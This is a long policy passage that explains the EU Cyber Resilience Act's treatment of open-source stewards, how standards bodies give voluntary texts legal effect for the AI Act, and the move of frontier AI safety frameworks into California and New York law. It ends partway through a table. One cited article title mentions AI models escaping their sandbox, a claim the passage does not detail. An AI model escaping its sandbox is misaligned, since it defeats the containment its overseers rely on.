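The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) applies to open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Recital 18 rejects the committee's approach. A project does not become commercial because of how its development was funded, because it has regular releases, or because manufacturers give it money or their staff write code for it. People who only contribute code to a project that someone else is responsible for have no duties under the regulation.

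The law defines a steward as "a legal person, other than a manufacturer" that has the purpose of giving sustained support to the development of particular open-source products and that ensures their viability. Support can mean hosting the code, managing the project or steering its development. The products must be intended for commercial use, for example as components of something a company sells. An individual cannot be a steward, however important their code is, and neither can an informal group unless national law gives it legal personality.

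Article 24 gives stewards three kinds of duty:

- They must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting of them. OpenSSF suggests that a published security file and a link for reporting flaws will cover this.
- They must cooperate with the national authorities that check products on the market, and give them the policy on request.
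- They must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, to the extent that they take part in developing the software. They must also report serious security incidents that affect the systems they provide for development, such as a break-in at a server that builds releases.

Stewards may not put the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, on the software they support. They also face no administrative fines for any breach, although a drafting error at first left this in doubt. The exemption originally covered paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article on penalties. Read literally, this exposed stewards to the highest fines, which are in paragraph 2 and apply to breaches such as failing to report an exploited flaw. In July 2025 the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changed the wording to "paragraphs 2 to 9".

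An authority that finds a steward in breach must order it to comply. Ignoring the order is a further breach, but it is also exempt from fines. Member states might be able to provide for other penalties, since the exemption covers only fines, but as written the steward's duties are close to soft law.

Most of the pressure will probably come from manufacturers, who do face fines. They must exercise due diligence over every component, so they have reason to prefer projects with a written policy and a record of prompt fixes. Aertsen expects this to push projects with many company contributors towards the CRA's requirements, even where the steward doesn't have to meet them.

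### A library, a server and a thermostat

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a free library that reads dates, with a donation link on its page. A foundation publishes a free web server, which many companies build into their products. A company sells an internet-connected thermostat that contains both. From 11 December 2027, they will have the following obligations.

| | Hobbyist's library | Foundation's server | Company's thermostat |
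|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Outside the CRA | Steward | Manufacturer |
| Before release | Nothing | A cybersecurity policy | Risk assessment, secure design, checks on both components, CE mark |
| After release | Nothing | Cooperation with authorities on request | Security updates, normally for at least five years |
| If attackers exploit a flaw | Nothing | A report, if the foundation helps to develop the server | A report, a warning to users and a fix |
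| Highest fine | None | None | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

If attackers start breaking into thermostats through a flaw in the library, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The company must also tell the hobbyist about the flaw, repair its own product and, where applicable, share the repair. The hobbyist is free to ignore both the message and the repair, and the company remains responsible for its thermostats either way. If intruders break into the machines on which the foundation builds its server, the foundation must report a serious incident.

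Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that a hobbyist who sells a paid edition is the manufacturer of that edition, while the free one stays outside the law. If the hobbyist sets up a company to sell the paid edition and publish the free one, the company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and may be the steward of the free one, so incorporating can also bring duties.

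Some of these answers depend on the guidance rather than the law. Recital 15 lists donations that exceed a product's costs among the possible signs of commerce, but the guidance does not treat a donation link as an intention to profit, even when donations exceed costs. The law's language versions also differ, though all 24 have equal legal force. Fermigier points out that the English definition of a steward excludes "a manufacturer", which might stop a company that makes any product from being a steward of something else. The French excludes "the manufacturer", meaning only the manufacturer of the software in question. The guidance allows more than either version, since one company can be the manufacturer of a program's paid edition and the steward of its free edition.

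That is convenient for companies that give away part of their software, but the European Commission can revise its guidance and courts do not have to follow it. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance, which includes 67 examples, as non-binding. Open-source projects get their strongest protection from the Act's articles, which create the category of steward and exempt stewards from fines. Much of the detail about what counts as commercial appears only in the recitals or the guidance.

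### What has applied since September 2026

Of the duties the CRA places on manufacturers and stewards, only manufacturers' duty to report is in force. It began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. Most other CRA rules will not apply to a product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. Fermigier explains that a company need not report an exploited flaw in a component if its own product never runs the faulty code. Companies submit reports by hand through an EU website that has about 20 text fields, accepts no attachments and cannot connect to their own systems.

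Stewards have no enforcement record because their duties start in December 2027, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026). Manufacturers' reporting deadline may still affect them, since a manufacturer that traces an attack to an open-source component may ask the maintainers for help. The reporting website did not accept voluntary reports when it opened, although stewards' policies will have to encourage developers to make them. The Commission also had not yet set up the voluntary security attestations that the law allows for open-source software.

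### Foundations and the supporting rules

The CRA's requirements are broad. For example, manufacturers must repair vulnerabilities "without delay", which doesn't specify a number of days. Technical standards will supply much of the missing detail, so whoever writes them will partly decide what manufacturers ask of open-source projects. The European Commission announced the first standard in November 2026, in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, with more than 30 in preparation.

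Open-source developers are poorly placed to take part in setting European standards. Aertsen notes that the standards bodies work through national delegations, paid membership or both, neither of which suits scattered volunteers. The Commission's draft request to these bodies asked them to ensure that the open-source community could participate effectively and to show how they had done so.

Eclipse set up the Open Regulatory Compliance (ORC) Working Group in September 2024 to fill this gap. By 2025 it had more than 50 members, including about 20 open-source foundations and companies such as Microsoft, Siemens, Bosch and Mercedes-Benz. The group has official liaison status with two of the three standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Eclipse also takes part in the work of the third, ETSI, and in the Commission's expert group on the CRA. The group has drafted an inventory of existing open-source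 practices in areas such as vulnerability handling. Its *Official FAQs*, part of a public website that Eclipse pays for, reproduces the Commission's answers and lists questions the Commission has yet to settle.

The group has also published a 25-page white paper on stewards. According to the heise article *Cyber Resilience Act*, the paper advises foundations on writing security policies and handling flaws, but does not settle which national authority would supervise a steward in complicated cases. The group points out that the paper does not concern most open-source projects, because they have no company or foundation behind them.

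### Who speaks for the maintainers

Most maintainers never elected the people who negotiated for them in Brussels. Before the law was final, Aertsen had warned that if free software looks "nicely organised to a policy maker", the policymaker is probably hearing only from its industry part. Volunteers have no trade association, and those who do take part are often paid to by an employer or a foundation. Foundations have also sometimes reduced individuals' say in how they are run. In 2016 the Linux Foundation removed its individual members' right to elect two directors. Its head, Jim Zemlin, replied that the balance between company and community seats had not changed, but the complaint was about who would choose the community's representatives.

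The law may further strengthen the larger foundations, because only an organisation can be a steward. OpenSSF already invites projects without a steward to join the Linux Foundation, which offers to take on their legal work and help them attract users and partners. Joining could help a tired maintainer, but it would also place more projects under an organisation that companies largely govern.

The outcome is the foundations' best reply to the charge that corporate members used them to escape responsibility, because it is hard to explain if the charge is true. Hobbyists with no foundation got no duties, which is a better result than the foundations got for themselves. The heaviest duties fell on manufacturers, some of which help fund the foundations. Manufacturers did have their own reason to protect maintainers, though, since they wanted free components to remain available. Their support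 in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that they would back volunteers when the two sides' interests conflict.

The working group's mailing list and documents are also public. Aertsen's organisation joined it despite the earlier warning, to work on the steward's role rather than the standards, and judged it "well worth a try". Maintainers who distrust a foundation can keep their projects outside it, or leave with a copy of the code, although they may have to give up the project's name. But staying outside does not protect volunteers from the standards, because manufacturers may ask every project they use for the same evidence.

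The interests of manufacturers and volunteers are most likely to conflict over money. A company that must vouch for a library can pay its maintainer, do the checking itself or ask the maintainer to do it for nothing. The CRA requires companies to share some of their repairs but not to pay for maintenance, and Fermigier lists who will pay maintainers among the unresolved questions. The attestation programmes could help, because the law says that manufacturers, users or public administrations should be able to pay for an assessment that the developers could not afford. That money would pay for checking the code, but would not necessarily go to the person who has to fix it.

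## Standards bodies: how a voluntary text gains legal effect

The Cyber Resilience Act leaves much of its detail to technical standards. A standard is a published specification, such as the format of an email or the strength of a ladder, that anyone may follow or ignore. Most come from private organisations that cannot fine anyone, but some become very hard to ignore. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) relies on engineers to adopt its standards, which they do because computers need shared rules to communicate. Under an arrangement with the EU, some standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC have legal effect.

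### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF writes many of the protocols, or shared technical rules, that computers use to exchange data over the internet, including the one that encrypts web traffic. It has no members. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and participants speak for themselves, not for an employer or a country. *Defining the IETF*, an IETF document from 2002, describes it as unincorporated, so like Debian it relies on other legal entities. In 2018 the Internet Society, an American non-profit, set up a company to handle the IETF's money and contracts, but that company has no authority over the standards.

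A proposal starts as a draft that anyone can post. If a working group takes it up, participants argue over it on a public mailing list, sometimes for years, until the group's chair judges, without counting votes, that they have reached rough consensus. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that five people with an unanswered technical objection can outweigh a hundred supporters, but an objection the group has properly considered need not stop a text, even if the objector is still unhappy. In meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for the option they prefer, to get a sense of the room without an exact count. Anyone can then comment during a "last call" of at least two weeks, and a steering group of senior engineers approves the text or sends it back. Ten volunteers, drawn at random from regular participants, nominate the steering group's members.

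*A Mission Statement for the IETF* (2004), by Harald Alvestrand, then the IETF's chair, says that calling a text a standard implies no attempt to mandate or police its use. Software makers follow IETF standards anyway, because a browser that used its own encryption method could not open anyone else's website. Many of them also helped write the standards and tested drafts in their products. Adoption is slow where the incentive to be compatible is weak. The IETF first specified IPv6 in 1995 to replace an internet addressing system that was running out of addresses. Thirty years later, only about half of Google's users connected over IPv6, because the old system still worked.

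People who lose an argument at the IETF can also take their idea to another standards body. In 2016 a trade group for large American financial companies asked the working group on web encryption to keep an older method in the next version of its standard, because banks used it to inspect traffic on their own networks. The method also let anyone who stole a server's key read traffic recorded earlier, and the group left it out. Two years later ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, published a variant of the new version that allowed such inspection again.

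### Votes by national delegations

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have one member body per country, such as Germany's DIN. An individual who wants to influence an ISO standard normally has to work through a national body. Experts write the drafts, and each national body has one vote on them.

CEN and CENELEC, which deals with electrical engineering, are private organisations that work in much the same way at European level, except that larger countries' votes weigh more in the final decision. When they adopt a European standard, each national body must publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standard, whereas national bodies have no such duty for ISO standards.

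| | IETF | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Any individual | Mainly experts appointed by national bodies |
| Who decides | A chair judges consensus and a steering group approves | National bodies vote |
| Who can read working drafts | Everyone | Participants, until the draft opens for public comment |
| Price of the finished text | Free | National bodies usually sell it |
| Legal effect in the EU | None, unless a law or contract requires it | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission cites it |

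IETF participants aren't equal, even though the process is open, because many regulars work for large technology companies that pay for their time and travel. A volunteer who can't attend meetings can still read every draft and every argument about it, whereas most people affected by a CEN or CENELEC standard see it only when it is nearly finished.

### From a request to the Official Journal

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems for uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as high-risk. Their providers must achieve, among other things, an "appropriate level of accuracy", a phrase too vague for an engineer to know what to measure. The vagueness is deliberate, because since 1985 the EU has limited many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the detail to harmonised standards, which a recognised European body writes at the Commission's request.

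The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. One AI standard, EN 18286 on companies' quality management, has completed every stage.

1. The Commission sends a request. It asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and replaced the request in 2025 to match the final text.
2. A committee writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law to the experts but neither draft nor vote.
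3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. EN 18286 was about to reach it in October 2025.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard.
5. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request.
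6. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026.
7. A company that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can follow EN 18286 or use its own quality management system. If it follows the standard, a regulator who thinks its quality management breaks the AI Act has to show why. If it uses its own system, it has to prove the system is good enough. The choice matters more to makers of some biometric systems, who may assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards but otherwise need an outside assessor. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the Act supplies the obligation and the standard supplies the precision. The standard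 is formally voluntary, but a company that declines it takes on extra cost and legal risk.

After the Commission approves and cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

EN 18286 covers one article of the AI Act, on how a company organises and documents its work. It doesn't settle how accurate a system must be or how to test it for bias, so CEN and CENELEC's claim in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" overstates its reach. No other AI Act standard appears to have reached the Official Journal by early December 2026. The cybersecurity standard went to enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as its forecast publication date. The Cyber Resilience Act relies on the same procedure.

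### Late standards, later law

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, in 2023. Using it for the AI Act's article on quality management might have saved time, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable because the two differ fundamentally on what "risk" means and what the management system is for. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage the risks to its own goals very well and still reject job applicants unfairly.

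The 2023 request had called for the standards by the end of April 2025. Two months before that date, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary" shortcut. Comments on a draft approved at the enquiry would wait for the next version, and the draft would skip the formal vote, though EN 18286 still went to one.

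Most of the high-risk rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, when companies would have had to meet requirements whose details did not exist. Legislators adopted a regulation postponing the rules on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal nine days before they were due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) gives two reasons for the postponement: the standards were delayed, and national governments were slow to set up their supervisory systems. The rules for uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The private committees writing the standards had no power to change the Act's deadlines, but their delay helped to postpone them by a year or more.

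As a fallback, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. *CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) argues that such texts can be less transparent and less practical, because fewer independent experts contribute, and that the Commission should use them only in exceptional cases. The transparency criticism is hard to accept from organisations that keep their own working drafts private, but the practical point is fair. Copyright is another obstacle. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* notes that nobody has settled how copyright affects the use of existing standards in these texts. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps.

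### State laws that credit NIST's framework

Some American states give voluntary texts legal effect by protecting companies that follow them. Ohio set a precedent in 2018 by giving companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme followed the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar one. NIST, a federal agency that cannot regulate AI companies, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after comments from more than 240 organisations. The framework groups good practice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST describes it as voluntary, but state legislatures have since offered legal protection to companies that follow it.

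*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes Colorado's SB 24-205 as the first comprehensive state AI law for private companies. The law requires developers and users of AI to take "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination. As passed in 2024, it gave a defence to a company that had found and fixed its own violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect, and by October 2025 a task force was working on changes. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects a company that discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

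Colorado's legislature accepted an ISO standard that the Commission later found unfit for a similar purpose. The states do not review the texts they cite in the way the Commission does, and they do not have to wait for a committee to write one. The drawback is that these texts can be imprecise. NIST's framework, for example, sets no thresholds, so a court would have little basis for deciding whether a company had complied with it.

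The state laws also refer to the latest version of the framework, so NIST, a federal agency, can change what counts as a defence in Texas by revising it. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. That could leave states that rely on the framework to prevent discrimination with less guidance on the subject.

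### Who sits on JTC 21, and who pays

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in its January 2025 report, *Bias baked in*. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The group put academics at 16% and civil society at 9% in questions that the European Commission (2025) answered that month.

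The Commission replied to the Ombudsman with a different count, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. In that count, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Both counts may be right. If the 24 consultants describe themselves as independents, Corporate Europe Observatory's own figures leave company employees at 38% and everyone else at 62%. The dispute may therefore depend on whether a consultant who advises technology companies is independent of them. The counts do not identify who wrote which clause, and they are not evidence that companies weakened a particular requirement.

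Outsiders can't tell whom the committee's members represent, because the membership list on its private platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission has no official figures either. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes must not reveal others' identity or affiliation. Working documents are also kept within the committee. Campaigners proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which exclude people with conflicts of interest. The Commission refused because those rules would bar AI companies and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. That is a good reason to include companies, but the committee could include them and still publish the names of experts' employers and consultants' clients.

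Companies also have a financial advantage, since an employer that sells AI can treat years of meetings as a business expense. The EU partly offsets this with grants to four European organisations that represent weaker interests. The grants cover all standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21, according to the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
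| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group behind EN 18286 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These organisations can give their views, and two of them lead groups within JTC 21, but only national bodies vote on the final text.

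CEN and CENELEC answer that they have done more to inform the public about AI standards than is usual for other standards. They point to a public website for JTC 21, a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, and the enquiry, which is open to all interested parties through the national bodies. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, largely sided with the Commission in November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho still suggested ways for the Commission to push the standards bodies to be more open.

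### Can a committee settle a question of rights?

Earlier harmonised standards covered areas such as machine safety and the chemicals in toys. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) objects that the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights and fairness. The objection is strongest where a technical choice decides who is harmed.

Suppose a hiring tool screens two groups of applicants, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified for the job. In both groups, the tool passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, so it passes 56% of group A and 44% of group B. A standard could require equal error rates, which this tool achieves, or equal pass rates, which it does not. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, no tool that does better than chance can achieve both. Engineers can measure either quantity,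 but they can't determine from their technical expertise which one a fair society should want.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards adds to the difficulty because it calls for requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but also for standards that avoid interpreting the law. A committee that chose equal pass rates would be taking a position on what discrimination means, while one that let each company choose its own measure would leave room for arbitrary choices. EN 18286 largely avoids this problem because it concerns a company's procedures, but the problem will be harder to avoid in later standards on data and accuracy.

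ANEC takes part in the standards system and wants to keep it. In *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, it argues that standards must remain technical and follow political decisions. It wants the Commission to write clearer requests and keep final responsibility for compliance with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This seems the better division of labour. The request could specify which kind of unfairness matters most, and the committee could then work out how to measure it. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements, so a rejected applicant can still sue under equality law whatever standard the company followed.

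### Two rulings on whether standards are law

In October 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it, because it had legal effects and the Commission controlled how it was developed. The case began when James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, sued a supplier over crushed rock containing pyrite, a mineral that made the floors of a Dublin youth centre crack. A European standard covered such material, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret it. The court said it could, but added that the standard did not bind Irish judges deciding a dispute over a private contract.

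The ruling made the Commission answerable for standards it does not write. The Commission began to check them more strictly, and it now acknowledges a duty of "detailed monitoring". But it says it may not interfere in a standard's technical content once the standard meets the legal requirements. That distinction is hard to apply to the hiring example, where the choice between equal error rates and equal pass rates is both technical and legal.

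Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright, and a lower EU court agreed in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024), because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards. National standards bodies sell standards to help fund the system, so free access threatens part of their income.

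The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It told the Ombudsman that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no equivalent right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On this view, EN 18286 became part of EU law, and the public gained the right to read it, on 14 October 2026, three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. People outside the committee could comment during the enquiry but could not follow the arguments that produced the draft.

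The EU is now revising its 2012 regulation on standards. Guillaume Roty, the head of the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing in March 2026 that one aim was to carry out the court's rulings, according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil-society groups. The IETF's Internet Architecture Board (2025) sent comments on the revision. The Commission has since published its proposal. It includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, and would benefit open-source organisations that work on standards, according to Adach's (2026) *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an article for OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open technology. The Parliament and member states still have to turn the proposal into law.

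## Frontier AI safety frameworks: from an evaluators' proposal to state law

European standards bodies have worked on AI since 2021 and so far have one standard in the Official Journal. Separate rules for the most capable AI models went from a research group's proposal to a state law in two years. They are based on the idea that a developer should state in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards each will trigger. The published document is called a frontier safety framework, and "frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models. California made these frameworks compulsory for the largest developers in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed. The original proposal also included a promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, but none of the three states requires this.

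### A conditional promise

ARC Evals, a small group in California that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, published the proposal in September 2023. It became an independent non-profit, METR, later that year. It wanted each developer to adopt a "responsible scaling policy", scaling being the practice of training ever larger models with more computing power. The policy would have five parts:

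- Limits: the test results that would show a model was too dangerous for the developer's current precautions.
- Protections: the precautions themselves, such as security against theft.
- Evaluation: tests frequent enough to catch warning signs early.
- Response: a commitment to pause if a model's abilities passed the limits before the protections improved.
- Accountability: ways for outsiders to check that the company was keeping its policy, and a guard against rushed or secret changes.

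The conditional form made agreement easier, much as matching precautions to risks had at Asilomar. Someone who thought dangerous models were decades away could accept a conditional pause because they didn't expect it to take effect for decades.

Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, with advice from ARC Evals. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which it modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The models of the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or if it showed a low level of ability to act on its own. The policy then worked in steps:

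1. Anthropic would test for level 3 abilities each time the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, and at least every three months.
2. If a model reached level 3, Anthropic would have to protect it against theft and misuse to the standard for that level.
3. If those protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release until they were.

People who worried about AI immediately disagreed about the policy. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that such policies were the most realistic way to get a pause. Siméon Campos, head of the French non-profit SaferAI, objected that they let each company decide how much risk was acceptable. OpenAI adopted a similar document in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

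### Promises to governments

Seven AI companies had already made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, report what the models could do and protect the models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The pledges set no thresholds or penalties, and nobody was assigned to monitor them.

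Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the monitoring themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the wording of the pledges to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions, about trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children. They searched what each of the 16 companies had itself published up to the end of 2024, and gave a point only if this showed that the company had done what the indicator described.

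The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Across three indicators, the 16 companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points, and 11 of them earned none.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep their security measures private. Wang and colleagues also note that the pledge on weights made little sense for companies that largely do not develop models. The scores cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledges. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not verify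 the pledges than that companies ignored them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised something much closer to the ARC Evals proposal. Twenty eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI policies by the Washington think tank CSIS. Each company promised to publish a framework by February 2025 naming the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. In 2025 METR counted 12 companies that had published frameworks, and nobody could penalise the other signatories for not doing so.

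### The EU's code of practice

The EU indirectly attached a penalty to the idea of safety frameworks. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for models that pose a "systemic risk". Companies that sign must write a framework, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models' weights and report serious incidents. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with input from more than 1,000 participants.

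These companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act's duties bind them either way. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets those duties, while a company that declines, as Meta did, has to convince the European Commission some other way. Harmonised standards, which are eventually supposed to replace the code, work similarly. The Commission enforces the Act and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

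The EU rules also reach further than the American ones. Their computing threshold is a tenth of the one American states use, and the Commission can add smaller models it considers dangerous. The American laws concentrate on mass casualties and very costly damage, while CSIS notes that the risks covered by the EU rules include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

### SB 1047 and what California dropped

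Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, tried to put much stronger rules into California law in 2024. AI safety groups backed his bill, SB 1047. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, developers would have had to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down. ZwillGen, a law firm, says the bill also required safety procedures before training began and incident reports within 72 hours, and based penalties on a percentage of computing costs. The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power.

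OpenAI opposed the bill, and eight Californian members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were hypothetical. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give "a false sense of security". This objection can't fully explain the veto, because the replacement he signed a year later also covers only the largest models. KQED reports that Wiener had softened the replacement to overcome industry resistance.

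Newsom had meanwhile commissioned an expert review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage the risks and the state checks their claims. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around this approach. That version included outside audits, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

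### How a company can break SB 53 by breaking its own rules

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the security of weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

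California lets developers decide what their frameworks promise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. But a company that breaks a promise it has published violates the law.

Suppose a company's framework requires an outside laboratory to test the safeguards before release if a model can give expert help with a biological weapon. The company then builds such a model.

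| What the company does | Result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Releases the model without the outside test | Violation, even if nobody is harmed |
| Gets the test, learns that the safeguards are weak and releases the model anyway | Violation only if the framework sets out what must follow a bad result |
| States that the laboratory approved the safeguards when it did not | Violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
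| Removes the test from its framework, publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days, and releases the model | Lawful |

The law does not clearly require a company to publish a weaker framework before acting on it, so the public might learn of the change up to 30 days later. The company must justify the change, but no official can reject its justification. The rule still puts into law part of what ARC Evals meant by accountability, since a large developer can no longer abandon its framework in secret.

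In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the obligation comes from the statute, but the company decides how precise its promises are. Because the state can enforce every specific promise, the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague ones.

The highest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. Only the Attorney General can sue. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

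The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and large developers to send it regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Employees who assess or manage such risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. Most of this information stays confidential, but the emergency office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

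### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) differs greatly from the one the legislature first passed, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (New York State Senate, 2025).

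| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Test records | Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of results |
| Incidents to report | Include a serious failure of controls, if it is evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Same definition as California's |
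| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | The Attorney General can seek them | Not mentioned |
| Specialised regulator | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

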